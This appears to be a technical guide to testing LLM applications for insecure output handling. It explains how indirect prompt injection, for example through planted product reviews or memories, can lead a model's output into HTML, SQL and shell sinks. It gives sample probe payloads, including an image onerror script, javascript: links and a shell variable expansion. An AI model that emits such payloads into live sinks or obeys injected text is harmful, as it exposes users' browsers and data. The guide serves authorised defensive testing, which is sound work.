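# Test payloads and reporting formats for insecure output handling in LLM applications

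## How text from a language model becomes code in another program

Insecure output handling is a security fault in which an application passes the output of a large language model (LLM) to another program without the checks or encoding that program needs. The receiving program may be a web browser, a database or a command shell, all of which carry out instructions they receive as text. If the output contains characters that have a special meaning in the receiving program, that program may run part of the output as code. As with older injection faults, the result can be an attacker's script running in a customer's browser, an unintended database query or a command run on the company's server.

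The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software risks, has included insecure output handling in all three editions of its list for LLM applications. OWASP (2026) released the newest edition in August 2026. In the previous edition, *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* describes the fault as insufficient "validation, sanitization, and handling" of model output before it passes to other components. Validation means checking that the text has the expected form, and sanitization means removing its dangerous parts. Encoding is equally important and means rewriting special characters so that the next program shows or stores them instead of acting on them.

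### A support assistant with three sinks

For example, a shop might have a support assistant on its website. When a customer types a question, the application around the model builds a prompt from the shop's instructions, the customer's message and any documents that seem relevant, such as product reviews, earlier support tickets or order notes. The model returns text, which the application uses in three places. It inserts the reply into the chat window as HTML. It takes a surname or order number from the model's output and puts it in an SQL query to the orders database. When the chat ends, it exports a log by running a shell command that includes a short title the model wrote for the conversation.

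Security engineers call each of these places a sink, a point where text enters a program that may interpret it as code. The model produces only a string of characters. Whether the program treats a character as data or code depends on the sink's grammar and the character's syntactic position.

Suppose a customer named O'Neill asks where a parcel is. The model extracts the surname correctly, and the application pastes it between quotation marks into a query:

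`SELECT status FROM orders WHERE surname = 'O'Neill'`

The database treats the apostrophe after the O as the end of the surname. It then tries to parse the remaining letters as SQL, fails, and returns an error. No one intended an attack, but the database treated part of a customer's name as part of the command. An attacker could choose characters after the apostrophe that form valid SQL, and the database would run them.

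The other two sinks have their own versions of the accident. A customer asks how to put a word in bold in a product review, and the model answers, accurately, that the customer should type `<b>` in front of it. The browser finds a bold tag in the reply, hides the tag and thickens the rest of the sentence. Another chat ends with the title "Returns & refunds", and the application runs this:

`export-log --title Returns & refunds`

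In a shell, an ampersand outside quotation marks ends a command. If the unquoted title is `Returns & refunds`, the shell starts an export with the title "Returns" and then looks for a program called `refunds`. Most computers have no such program, so the only trace is an error message and a badly named log.

| Character | In the text of a web page | Inside a quoted SQL value | In an unquoted part of a shell command |
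|---|---|---|---|
| `<` | opens a tag if a letter follows | ordinary text | takes input from a file |
| `'` | ordinary text | ends the value | opens a quoted passage |
| `&` | may begin a code for a special character | ordinary text | ends the command and runs it in the background |
| `;` | ordinary text, except at the end of such a code | ordinary text | ends the command |

No single cleaning step works for every sink. Many HTML encoders turn an apostrophe into `&#39;`, which is harmless in a web page. In a database query, the same step makes the application search for a customer who does not exist, and in an unquoted shell command it adds an ampersand and a semicolon. OWASP recommends encoding by destination, with HTML encoding for web content and SQL escaping for database queries. For databases it also recommends parameterised queries, in which the application sends the statement with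 a placeholder and supplies the value separately, so that the database never parses the value as SQL. Similarly, the application can avoid the shell by starting the export program directly and passing it the title as one argument.

### How an attacker's text reaches the sink

To turn such an accident into an attack, someone needs to influence what the model writes. They usually do this through prompt injection, text that changes what a model does against its operator's wishes. The injection is direct if the user types it, and indirect if the model reads it in a document or in the result of a tool it has called. Models are vulnerable to it because they receive instructions and data as one sequence of tokens, the small units in which they read and write text. Eric (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, a Taiwanese developer site's reading of the official 2026 document, reports that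 OWASP gives this as the reason models do not distinguish the two.

Who is harmed depends partly on whether the injection is direct or indirect. In a direct injection, a shop customer who steers the assistant into producing a script will, in the simplest case, run it only in their own browser. The risk grows if the shop stores the chat and a staff member later opens it. It is greater still with indirect injection, where an attacker writes a product review that the assistant reads while answering someone else. The attacker's script can then run in that person's browser as part of the shop's own page, which is a form of cross-site scripting (XSS).

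*なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column from the Japanese IT company NTTデータ先端技術, reproduces OWASP's 2026 text on attackers who plant instructions in a "low-privilege but trusted channel", such as an issue tracker, a feedback form or a support ticket. The model that reads the planted text then acts with its own, higher credentials and does things the attacker could not have done directly.

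*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) uses the term "LLM-mediated web attacks" for attacks in which attacker-controlled input passes through an LLM application, changes form, and reaches a traditional web-application sink. The model may generate the dangerous string itself, decode it from something unreadable, or translate a plain English request into SQL. A filter that checks the customer's message for script tags or SQL keywords can therefore find nothing, even when the model's output contains both.

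Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe eight variants. For five, they cite earlier research or public reports: SQL injection, XSS, command injection, injection into page templates, and access to other users' records. They constructed the other three by analogy. One of these is the case in which a server sends requests to addresses an attacker picks, which they later tested in their own application, TicketOracle. All three of the shop's sinks fall under the five documented variants.

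### Steering, output handling and permissions

Prompt injection, insecure output handling and excessive permissions often occur in the same incident, and people use the terms loosely. Each can also occur alone, and the shop provides a separate example of each.

A malicious review causes the assistant to tell customers that the shop has closed. The application encodes the reply properly, so the browser shows it as plain text and no code runs. This is prompt injection without insecure output handling. The harm is real, but the chat window's code has no fault to repair.

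Mr O'Neill's apostrophe is an example of insecure output handling without prompt injection. The model produced the output the shop asked for. The only fault is in the line of code that pastes a surname into a query, and that fault exists even without an attacker.

An assistant with excessive permissions might only need to read orders but connect to the database with an account that can also delete them. If a customer asks it to clear an old order, the application issues a well-formed, parameterised deletion. The fault is the account's permission to delete orders, since the query correctly keeps data separate from code. OWASP calls this wider problem excessive agency, which an SC Media article produced with OWASP explains as giving an AI system more functionality, permissions or autonomy than it needs.

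OWASP's texts separate these less strictly than the shop does. *LLM02*, the original entry on insecure output handling, treats excess privileges and indirect prompt injection as conditions that increase the impact of the fault, which fits the separation above. But in one attack scenario from the 2025 entry, a user asks a chat feature for a query that deletes every table, and the application runs it without checking it. The model wrote the entire statement, so nothing breaks out of a quoted value and there is no value to put in a parameter. A parameterised query would therefore not have helped, but an account without the right to delete tables would have, as would a check on which statements the application accepts.

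Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe work by Pedro and colleagues on a chatbot whose database account could access every table and run any type of SQL statement, although the user was an outside visitor with no database access. With an ordinary sentence, the visitor could get the chatbot to run a query that the visitor should never have been able to run. A tester who reports this as "SQL injection" and recommends escaping quotation marks sends the engineer to the wrong line of code.

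### Where the fault usually lies

The repair is usually needed in the code that passes the model's text to the receiving program. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian conclude that the model usually carries an attacker's influence to a component that was already unsafe, rather than creating the vulnerability itself. MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains the standard catalogue of software weaknesses, makes a similar point in a research note in *CWE-1426*, its entry on unvalidated AI output. It observes that many real vulnerabilities blamed on prompt injection look like typical injection faults, except that the input comes from a model instead of directly from an adversary.

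MITRE aptly compares this to second-order SQL injection, in which an application safely stores a hostile value as data. Later, another part of the application fetches the value and pastes it into a new query without precautions, because the programmer assumed that anything in the company's own database must be clean. Developers can easily make the same assumption about model output, because it comes from inside the application, it is usually well written, and they asked for it. OWASP advises treating the model as any other user, which in practice means being as suspicious of its output as of text entered into a form on a public website.

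An unsafe sink remains unsafe whichever model supplies its input. Even the best-behaved model available will write `O'Neill` when a customer has that name, and will explain the bold tag to someone who asks. The choice of model does affect how often an attack gets through, as Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian found that susceptibility varied a great deal from one model to another. The route that hostile text takes can also be hard to trace. In *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, a survey of web security and LLMs, Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) point out that older work on web faults assumed deterministic processing and clear boundaries between trusted and untrusted parts, and that LLM applications have neither. MITRE lists reliance on input filtering and the model's training among the ways the weakness gets into products, because developers assume that these work better than they do.

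### OWASP's names and the weakness numbers

OWASP has ranked this category lower in each edition of its list. The first list, in 2023, placed it second (LLM02) and called it "Insecure Output Handling". The 2025 list renamed it "Improper Output Handling" and moved it to fifth (LLM05). The definition hardly changed, but the examples, which had covered only shells and browsers, expanded to include SQL queries, file paths and email templates. The 2026 list places it last (LLM10).

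OWASP attributes the new order to a test of its experts' judgement against thousands of recorded incidents. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an analysis by a vendor of security scanners, calls this the furthest fall on the list but notes that the entry's scope grew. The entry now covers terminal windows, which interpret hidden character sequences for colour and cursor movement, so a terminal is another sink when the shop's staff open an exported log in it. It also covers chat displays that fetch an image or other resource as soon as an answer mentions its address, since the request itself can carry private data out. Invicti attributes the fall to the risks above it becoming more urgent. A low rank in a list of ten is weak evidence about the risk in any particular application, and no reason to consider an application safe if it pastes model output into a shell.

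Because of the renumbering, a finding that cites "LLM05" without the year is ambiguous. The code meant supply chain vulnerabilities in the first list, improper output handling in the 2025 list, and data and model poisoning in the 2026 list.

The numbers in MITRE's catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), are more stable. Each one identifies a kind of mistake, whatever the product. Three of them fit the shop's sinks: CWE-79 (cross-site scripting) for the chat window, CWE-89 (SQL injection) for the order lookup, and CWE-78 (operating-system command injection) for the log export. MITRE discourages using CWE-1426, "Improper Validation of Generative AI Output", for real vulnerabilities, although its name seems to fit all three. A working group wrote that entry in June and July 2024 and chose to publish quickly and refine it later, and MITRE warns that people frequently misread it. MITRE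 asks analysts to look for the root cause first, and to consider CWE-94 if output goes straight into a component that executes code, or CWE-116 if the product failed to encode output that it should have encoded.

The warning seems justified. GCVE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists only three vulnerabilities under CWE-1426. One of them, in the messaging product Mattermost, let users find out when others had read a channel. According to its description, the fault was a missing permission check and involved no model output. Researchers also disagree about how to classify these weaknesses. Singh and colleagues file CWE-79 and CWE-89 under prompt injection, and CWE-116 and CWE-502 (unsafe loading of stored objects) under improper output handling. Their scheme classifies an attack by where it began. The number that identifies the sink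 is more useful to the engineer who has to change a line of code. MITRE's own example shows how to record both, by describing a fault in a ChatGPT interface as a chain in which unvalidated model output (CWE-1426) leads to cross-site scripting (CWE-79).

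## What a harmless probe must show

A probe is a test input used to find out whether a sink treats text as code. The fault usually lies in the code between the model and the sink, so the evidence has to come from there, and the model's reply is often unreliable evidence. A good probe also leaves the system unchanged, which rules out most of the inputs an attacker would use.

Each probe contains a marker, a unique and meaningless string such as `zq41` that the tester can trace through the application. Before the test, the tester also sets an oracle, the rule for judging from the observations whether the test found a fault. An oracle such as "the reply contains `zq41`" is easy to automate but nearly useless, because a model can repeat a string without any sink acting on it.

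### Four levels of proof

A report of insecure output handling makes up to four separate claims, and each needs its own observation.

| Level of proof | What to observe | Wrong conclusion from stopping there |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Production: the model produced the marker and the special characters around it | The model's raw output, before the application changes it | The application is vulnerable |
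| 2. Arrival: the text reached the sink unchanged | The exact string in the call to the sink | Nothing protects the sink |
| 3. Interpretation: the sink treated the text as code | An effect that appears only if the program parsed the text | The effect is a security fault |
| 4. Power: the result gave someone a power that the application's rules deny them | Data or an action that the test account should not have | Output handling is the cause |

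A model's producing a test payload is little evidence of insecure output handling. If a customer asks the shop's assistant how to put `zq41` in bold, the model should write `<b>zq41</b>`, so that output alone is not a fault. In 2024, the rules of OpenAI's bug bounty, a programme that pays outside researchers for security faults, excluded the content of prompts and responses unless it had an "additional directly verifiable security impact". Some automated tools still check only whether the model produced the payload. The documentation of NeuralTrust, a vendor of AI security tools, describes a signature test whose scenarios are tagged LLM05. The test fails as soon as the model's output contains the test signature, so a shop that encoded every reply correctly would still fail it.

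The model may change an unusual surname to an ordinary one, and the application may trim, translate or encode the text before it reaches the sink. The tester can check whether the probe arrived intact by reading the string passed to the sink, either from a log line just before the call or from a stand-in that records what it receives. An intact probe does not by itself show a fault. `O'Neill` must reach a parameterised query with its apostrophe, because that is the customer's name, and many page frameworks encode text only when they insert it into the page.

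If the marker never arrives, the tester has learned nothing about the sink and should not record a pass. For applications that retrieve documents, OWASP AI Exchange's online guide *AI security testing* similarly recommends sending a test document through the real ingestion process and confirming that retrieval returns it before testing whether the model acts on it. Otherwise, if the search index never picked up the document, the tester could wrongly conclude that the model resisted the attack.

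To show that the chat window interpreted the markup, the tester looks for a bold element in the browser's parsed page rather than the characters `<b>`, which would also be present in a safely encoded reply. Whether that element is a fault depends on the design, since the shop may want its assistant to use bold text. *Generative AI Models* (2024), a report for industry and authorities, describes a web application that solves mathematical problems by having a model write code, running it and returning the result. A correct answer from that application shows that code ran, which its designers intended. OpenAI likewise treats code that runs inside its isolated Python sandbox as a product feature.

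The last level therefore requires a comparison with the application's rules. OWASP likens improper output handling to giving users "indirect access to additional functionality", so the tester first needs to know what the account can ordinarily do. Even if the account clearly gains access, improper output handling may not be the cause. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a case where a public chatbot gave other customers' email addresses and shipping details to anyone who supplied an order number, because the application didn't check who was asking before looking up the order. No sink interpreted data as code, so encoding the model's output would have changed nothing.

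### OWASP's test for unsafe outputs

OWASP's AI Testing Guide, which OWASP classes as an incubator project, covers this fault in test AITG-APP-05, "Testing for Unsafe Outputs". The test aims to determine whether model outputs can cause code injection, XSS, SQL injection, command injection or similar attacks when connected systems process them, according to mastepanoski's *owasp-ai-testing*, a third-party summary written as instructions for AI agents.

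In that summary the tester works through five steps:

1. Write prompts that lead the model to produce script for a web page.
2. Test for SQL injection through queries that the model generates.
3. Attempt command injection through shell commands that the model suggests.
4. Test whether addresses written by the model make the server send requests it should not send.
5. Check that the application encodes and sanitises output when it displays it.

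The summary lists three signs of a fault: the output contains executable code, a downstream system executes commands that the model generated, or an injected script appears in the interface. These signs are not equally strong evidence. Executable code in the output shows only that the model produced it, as any assistant that answers programming questions will do. Execution shows that a downstream system interpreted the output, but the maths application above would show this too. A script in the interface shows interpretation if the browser ran it, but only production if the browser displayed it as text. A tester who follows the five steps still has to check what the application's rules allow.

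Of the remedies in the summary, encoding for the destination and parameterised queries prevent model output from being interpreted as code, while a sandbox lets the code run but limits what it can do.

The summary is a convenient outline but does not replace the guide. It gives the number of test cases as 44, while OWASP's repository contains 32 test files, 14 of them for the application layer. The title can also mislead, because NeuralTrust uses "unsafe outputs" mainly for hateful or otherwise harmful content and links its tests to AITG-APP-12, which covers toxic output. A tool that advertises tests for unsafe outputs may therefore never examine a sink.

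### Control runs

A control run repeats the test with an ordinary input, to show that the probe caused the observed effect. If an order lookup returns an error for a surname with an apostrophe, the tester also looks up a test customer with a plain surname. An error in both cases may only mean that the orders database is down. OWASP AI Exchange similarly recommends that testers confirm that each defence works under normal conditions before they attack it, so that they can tell a defence that failed under attack from one that never worked.

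The most informative control differs from the probe in only one respect. If the probe is a surname with an apostrophe, that control is a second test customer whose surname is identical except for the apostrophe, which narrows the explanation for any difference in the results to that character. An unrelated plain surname shows that the lookup works, but it differs from the probe in length, spelling and perhaps how the model handles it.

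Model output also varies from run to run, so a single run in which the probe has no visible effect proves little. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* reports that OpenAI's separate safety bounty accepts reports of agent hijacking only if the attack succeeds at least half the time.

### When the model can supply the answer itself

The classic probe for code execution is a simple calculation, such as `{{7*7}}`. A tester sends it to a site that may pass text to a template engine, a program that fills in the blanks of a page or email. Many template engines also calculate whatever is between double braces. If the page shows 49, the engine did the calculation, because nothing else that handled the text could multiply.

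The template injection probe `{{7*7}}` checks whether a template engine evaluates the expression and shows 49 on the page. In an LLM application, this result is ambiguous because the model may do the multiplication itself and send `49` to the engine. Larger numbers are not a reliable remedy, since current models can multiply long numbers, either by reasoning or with a calculator tool. A tester can resolve the ambiguity by checking the string the engine received. If it was `{{7*7}}` and the page shows 49, the engine did the multiplication, and if it was `49`, the model did. The ambiguity does not arise in a component test, which feeds fixed text straight to the receiving program with no model running, so the probe still works there.

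A database's version string is also weak evidence that a query ran. Testers like to request it because it is harmless to read and seems hard to fake, but models are trained on many version strings from manuals and forum posts, and can write a plausible one for a database they never reached. OpenAI's bug bounty rules address this by excluding reports in which someone got the model "to pretend to be a computer and execute code".

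The same rules required researchers who believed they had run code outside the Python sandbox to submit the output of `uname -a`, which prints operating system details. They also included a sample of its output inside the sandbox, with a kernel date of 2016. Willison, in *OpenAI Public Bug Bounty*, found this description more useful than OpenAI's official documentation. The sample helps staff reject mistaken reports quickly, but it is weaker as proof of an escape, because a model can produce a line that differs from the sample as easily as one that matches.

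A planted value is a random secret that the tester stores where only the sink can read it. Its appearance shows that the sink acted, because a model's chance of guessing 16 random hexadecimal digits in one try is 1 in 16^16, or about 1 in 18 quintillion.

This calculation holds only if the model has no other way to get the value. The tester must keep it out of the probe, the prompt, any document the assistant can retrieve and anything the assistant's normal tools can reach. In the shop, an order's status field would be a bad place for the secret if an ordinary order lookup returns that field, because the secret could then appear without any injection. A control run will expose this mistake. The tester also needs a new value for each run, because once a value has appeared in a conversation, the model can copy it from there.

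Some sinks return nothing visible. In one scenario in Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian's TicketOracle, the assistant requests an internal address that deletes a user and returns an empty response. The assistant truthfully reports the empty response, so an oracle that checks only the chat would miss the deletion. The researchers gave the application a separate audit file to confirm such effects.

Where the tester cannot read such a file, a callback may serve instead. The probe makes the tested system send a network request to the tester's own server, at an address used only for that run. A callback shows that something fetched the address, but it may not have been the sink. A chat program may fetch a preview of any link it displays, and some models can open web pages themselves. The tester can check where the request came from and, as a control, place a second unique address in an ordinary sentence.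 If something fetches that address too, the callback is not evidence of injection.

The sink's log is often the best evidence, because it can record the statement the database parsed or the program the shell started. Using it requires the owner's cooperation, which an authorised tester can ask for.

### When the model hides a real result

A probe may also succeed at the sink without any sign of it appearing in the chat. TicketOracle's assistant truncates each tool response to a fixed length, and the model then rewrites it in natural language. Truncation would remove a planted value near the end of a long response. The model could replace the value with a phrase such as "an internal reference", or might withhold it if it looks like a password.

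A short value planted at the start of the response is more likely to survive, but no value makes the chat a reliable record. OWASP AI Exchange advises that effects in downstream systems are usually better detected in those systems than by scanning the model's output. For document retrieval, it says that a search component fails the test if it returns text the user has no right to see, even if the model declines to use that text, because the data has already crossed the boundary. By the same reasoning, a tester should not record an order lookup as safe just because the assistant declined to repeat what the database returned.

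### Conditions for harmlessness

A tester needs permission for every system the probe will touch. An LLM application often involves several companies, and the shop can authorise tests of its own chat window and database but not of the model provider's service or an outside tool. OpenAI's safety bounty requires tests of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools, to comply with the terms of service of any third party.

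The tester should use accounts and data created for the test, preferably on a copy of the application that no customer uses. Two accounts are enough to test whether one customer can read another's data, because one account can try to read an order planted in the other. In the chatbot case that Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recount, the demonstration included requests for several orders at once and returned real customers' details, although two test accounts would have proved that the same check was missing. AppSec Labs, a security testing company, lists a non-production environment and a source of truth for checking the answers among the prerequisites for a related test of decisions based on model output.

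The proof should not include any real user's data. OpenAI's bug bounty rules restrict researchers to their own accounts and require anyone who comes across other people's data to stop testing, report it immediately and delete all copies. Deletion is harder in an LLM application than in most others because a reply may remain in the chat history, the provider's logs and the assistant's stored memory.

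A probe's effect should be read-only, or at least reversible. Sending only GET requests, the kind a browser uses to load a page, does not guarantee this. TicketOracle's tool is limited to GET requests, but some of the internal addresses it can reach delete users and events. A tester who fetches an unfamiliar internal address, assuming this is safe, could remove an account, so a known address that returns planted data is a better target.

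A harmless probe also performs one bounded action. A probe stored in a public product review will reach every customer whose question brings up that review, so the tester should post the review on a hidden test product. An assistant that retries failed tool calls may repeat an action meant to happen once, so the tester should find out the retry limit beforehand.

The marker should identify the test to other people. If the shop's security staff have a list of markers with dates and a contact, an engineer who finds `zq41` in a log can look it up instead of declaring a break-in.

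The same string makes cleanup possible because the tester can search for it in reviews, chats, exported logs and the assistant's memory. OWASP AI Exchange recommends checking that deleting a source document also removes it from the search index and any cache. Memory deserves particular attention because a forgotten probe could resurface when the model retrieves it in a later, unrelated session. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe attacks that use planted memories in this way.

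### A bad probe and its replacement

Suppose the tester suspects that the shop's log export runs part of a conversation's title as code. A careless probe would request a title that ends the export command and adds another to print the server's configuration file. If the fault exists, the live database password may end up in an exported log, in the chat and in the model provider's records, and the shop will have to change it. The probe is also inconclusive, because configuration files follow familiar patterns and the model may have made up the one the assistant displays.

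For the harmless version, the tester works on a test copy of the shop. The tester gives the export service an environment variable, a named value that a program receives when it starts. The variable is called `PROBE_ZQ41` and holds sixteen random digits, here `c94e07d1b85a2f36`. From a test account, the tester then asks for the conversation to have this title:

`zq41-$PROBE_ZQ41`

A shell replaces a dollar sign and the variable name after it with the variable's value. The application's command becomes `export-log --title zq41-$PROBE_ZQ41`. If the shell parses the title, the exported log is titled `zq41-c94e07d1b85a2f36`. If the application passes the title safely as data, the log's title remains `zq41-$PROBE_ZQ41`.

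The tester saves the model's raw output as evidence that the model produced the title, and the command string that the application built as evidence that the title reached it. The random digits in the log are evidence that some program interpreted the title, since neither the tester's message nor the model's output contained them. One control uses the same title without the dollar sign, and that title should come through unchanged. Another runs the export program with the original title but without a shell. If the digits still appear, the export program itself replaces variable names, which is a different fault.

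This probe adds no command, reads one worthless secret and creates one log file. Afterwards the tester deletes the log, the conversation and the variable. A negative result applies only to the title tested. If the application puts the title between single quotation marks, the shell does not expand the variable, but an apostrophe in another title might still end the quotation. The tester would need another probe to check that.

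### Whether a harmless probe understates the impact

An obvious objection to a harmless probe is that a log file with an odd title does not look like an emergency. The person who sets the shop's priorities may postpone the repair, while a screenshot of the database password would get it done the same day. OpenAI's bug bounty rules let the company change a report's priority and reward based on likelihood or impact, so testers have some reason to want a dramatic demonstration.

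The tester can use the affected component's permissions to argue what the impact would be. In the log export, the shell that inserts a variable's value into a command's arguments also accepts command substitution. It runs a command written inside the text and inserts the output. Someone who controls the title could therefore run commands with the export service's rights. The tester lists those rights from the server's configuration, without using them. If the service can read the database password, the tester can report that without retrieving it.

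Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe the impact of command injection in an MCP server for Amazon's cloud. At a minimum, an attacker can run unintended commands with the server's privileges. If the server also holds cloud credentials, the attacker may be able to list or read whatever those credentials cover. The demonstration they cite used `whoami`, which only prints the name of the current account. The name is easy to guess, so it would be weak proof if it appeared only in a model's reply, but the engineer can use it to identify which account's permissions to examine.

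OpenAI's programmes give the reply some practical support. To claim a sandbox escape, a researcher had to supply the output of a read-only command, not stolen data. For harmful agent actions that its safety bounty does not list, OpenAI asks for "plausible and material harm", wording that allows a reasoned account of what could follow.

Permissions can overstate the danger, though, because another defence may block what they allow. A firewall could stop the export service from sending anything out, or an isolated container could keep it away from the customer database. The observed effect is therefore a lower bound on the impact, and the list of permissions is closer to an upper bound. If the shop's engineers believe that a particular defence prevents any harm beyond the observed effect, the tester can agree with them on a second bounded probe, such as planting a new value in a test file behind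 that defence and checking whether the export service can read it.

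## Testing web pages and chat displays

In a component test of the shop's chat window, the tester passes a fixed string, such as `<b>zq41</b>`, to the code that displays replies, in place of the model's answer. Because the string doesn't change, engineers can repeat the test automatically whenever they change the page. The test shows what the page does with the string, but not how likely a model is to write it.

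The same reply often appears in several places, and each needs its own test because each may have its own display code. The shop may save the reply in the customer's chat history, show it to staff in a support ticket and email a copy. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian call an attack "reflected" if the application displays the model's output at once, as DeepSeek's chat did in a case they describe. They call it "stored" if the application saves the output and later shows it to another user.

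### Four observations, from weakest to strongest

The raw string in the server's response is the weakest evidence. Many safe applications send `<b>zq41</b>` to the browser unchanged and then insert it with `textContent`, a browser property that creates text without parsing HTML. OWASP's *Cross Site Scripting Prevention Cheat Sheet* recommends this method and advises against encoding the text beforehand, because users would then see `&lt;b&gt;` on the screen. The raw string matters more if the server labels its response `text/html`, because a browser will parse the response as a page if it is opened directly, even if the developer meant it as data for a script.

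A new element carrying the marker in the parsed page is stronger evidence. The shop's page already has bold elements, so the tester adds a unique attribute, as in `<b data-zq41="1">zq41</b>`. Attributes that begin with `data-` have no effect unless the page's code uses them. If the parsed page contains an element with that attribute, the browser treated the reply as HTML. A parsing library can make the same check faster than a browser, but it doesn't run the page's scripts, so it misses anything they insert.

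Stronger still is a script that runs in a test browser and only sets a marker on the page:

`<img src="data:," onerror="document.documentElement.dataset.zq41='ran'">`

The image address is empty so that the browser makes no network request. When the image fails to load, its event handler adds a `data-zq41` attribute to the page's root element, where the tester can read it. A `<script>` tag is a less reliable probe because browsers do not run script elements that a page inserts through `innerHTML`, the property that parses a string as HTML. A page tested this way would appear to pass even though it would run an image's event handler.

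Testers have traditionally used a script that opens a pop-up box, but in some frames the script may run without the box appearing. According to WHATWG's *The iframe element*, part of the HTML standard, a frame from another origin (roughly, another site) cannot show these boxes.

A callback, meaning a request to the tester's own server, is the strongest observation because it shows an effect outside the browser. To check for one, the tester puts an image in the reply with an address on that server, such as `https://probe.example/zq41-01`, and watches for the request. An image can load without a script, so this callback does not show that the page runs scripts. A link normally sends a request only after a click, unless a preview service fetches it first.

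### Where the text lands

Each position where the text can land needs its own probe.

| Position | What changes the meaning | Harmless probe | What should stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page text | `<` and `&` | `<b data-zq41="1">zq41</b>` | HTML encoding, or insertion as text |
| Quoted attribute | the surrounding quotation mark, and `&` | `zq41" data-zq41="1` | attribute encoding, with the quotation marks kept |
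| Whole link address | the scheme, which is the part before the first colon | `zq41:test` | a list of allowed schemes |
| Value inside a link address | `&`, `#`, `+` and `%` | `zq41&extra=1` | percent-encoding, then attribute encoding |
| Rich HTML | any tag or attribute | `<b onclick="void 0">zq41</b>` | a sanitiser |
| Markdown | `*`, `[`, `!`, backticks and `<`, among others | `<i data-zq41="1">zq41</i>` and `[zq41](zq41:test)` | a sanitiser applied after conversion to HTML |
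| Email | the HTML characters in the body, and line breaks in a header | a link with the text `zq41` | HTML encoding, and a mail library that rejects line breaks |
| Terminal | the escape byte and other control characters | `zq41` in green | removal of everything except printable text and chosen whitespace |

### Page text and attributes

OWASP lists five characters to encode in page text: `&`, `<`, `>`, `"` and `'`. A useful control is ordinary text that contains some of them, such as `5 < 6 & 7 > 2`, which should look the same on the page as in the model's output. If the page shows `&lt;` instead of `<`, the application has encoded the text twice, which is a display fault and not a security fault.

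In an attribute, the dangerous character is the one that ends the value. Suppose the shop shows each conversation's title as a tooltip, using `title="..."`. The probe `zq41" data-zq41="1` closes the value early and gives the parsed element a second attribute, `data-zq41`. If the application puts apostrophes around the value, the tester uses apostrophes in the probe too. If the value is unquoted, a space is enough to end it, which is why OWASP tells developers to always quote attribute values.

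HTML encoding isn't enough in an event-handler attribute, whose value the browser runs as JavaScript. Suppose the shop writes a customer's name into a button:

`<button onclick="greet('O&#39;Neill')">`

The application has encoded the apostrophe correctly for HTML, but the browser decodes `&#39;` before it runs the script. The script becomes `greet('O'Neill')`, which is a syntax error. The name O'Neill is therefore enough to reveal the flaw, because the button does nothing when clicked and the browser's console shows the error. OWASP recommends attaching a fixed function to the button and passing the name to that function as data.

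### Link addresses

An address that begins with `javascript:` runs as code when someone clicks it. It doesn't have to contain any of the five characters that HTML encoding replaces, so an application can encode a link correctly and still be unsafe. OWASP recommends accepting only `http` and `https` addresses.

The probe `zq41:test` uses an invented scheme that no program handles, so it is safe to click. If the page turns it into a link, the application does not restrict addresses to a list of allowed schemes. It might still block `javascript:` addresses, which the tester can check with `javascript:void(document.documentElement.dataset.zq41=1)`. This script only sets the marker. React 19, a library for building web pages, blocks `javascript:` addresses in links, so a React 19 page may turn the invented scheme into a link but refuse to run the script. OWASP says that React's block does not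 replace the application's own check of addresses.

The model may also supply only part of an address, such as the name in `https://shop.example/track?name=...`, where an ampersand begins a new parameter. If the model supplies the probe `zq41&extra=1`, the server should receive that whole string as the name. If it receives a separate `extra` parameter, the application did not percent-encode the value. HTML-encoding the whole address would not prevent this, because the browser restores the ampersand before sending the request.

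### Rich HTML and Markdown

If the shop wants its assistant to use bold text and lists, encoding every tag would break that formatting. The shop needs a sanitiser instead, which parses the HTML and removes anything outside a permitted set. OWASP recommends DOMPurify, an open-source sanitiser that runs in the browser. The probe `<b onclick="void 0">zq41</b>` tests whether the sanitiser keeps the bold element and removes the event handler, which does nothing if it runs.

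The tester should check the finished page as well as the sanitiser's output. web.dev's *Safe DOM manipulation with the Sanitizer API* explains that DOMPurify parses the text and returns a string, which the browser then parses again. The two results can differ, and attackers have reason to look for cases where they do. HTML also depends on where it is placed, so a table cell makes sense inside a table but not inside an ordinary block, and DOMPurify has to guess where the string will go. OWASP adds that any change to the text after sanitising can undo the protection.

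The newer Sanitizer API, built into the browser, avoids the double parsing. Mozilla's *Goodbye innerHTML, Hello setHTML* announced that Firefox 148 was the first browser to ship the standard version. Applications may fall back on DOMPurify in browsers without the API, so the same reply can pass through different sanitisers depending on the customer's browser. The tester needs at least one browser that has the API and one that doesn't.

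Models often format their answers in Markdown, a plain-text notation in which `**zq41**` makes zq41 bold. The application converts the Markdown to HTML, and many converters also accept raw HTML in it. TYPO3's *Rendering LLM Markdown server-side safely*, a guide for a web publishing system, warns that league/commonmark, a widely used PHP converter, lets raw HTML through by default, and that model output may contain `javascript:` links. The tester therefore first sends `**zq41**` as a control to confirm that the converter is running, then sends an HTML element, a link with the invented scheme and an image with a callback address.

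A sanitiser has to run after Markdown is converted to HTML. The Markdown link `[zq41](zq41:test)` contains no HTML tag, so an HTML sanitiser has nothing to remove until the converter turns it into a link. LangChain, which makes tools for building LLM applications, tells developers to sanitise the parsed output. A sanitiser that runs too early can also damage harmless answers. If a programming assistant explains the `<script>` tag inside a code sample, the sanitiser may remove the tag, even though the converter would have shown it as text. A code sample is therefore another useful control.

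### Email and terminals

OWASP lists unescaped model output in email templates as a route to phishing. Mail programs generally don't run scripts, so a script that fails to run doesn't show that the template is safe. A better probe is `<a href="https://probe.example/zq41-mail">zq41</a>`, sent to a test mailbox. If the message shows a working link with the text `zq41`, someone who controls the model's output could put a convincing link into a genuine email from the shop. A callback is weaker evidence here than in a chat window, because mail providers often fetch images themselves and security filters open links to scan them.

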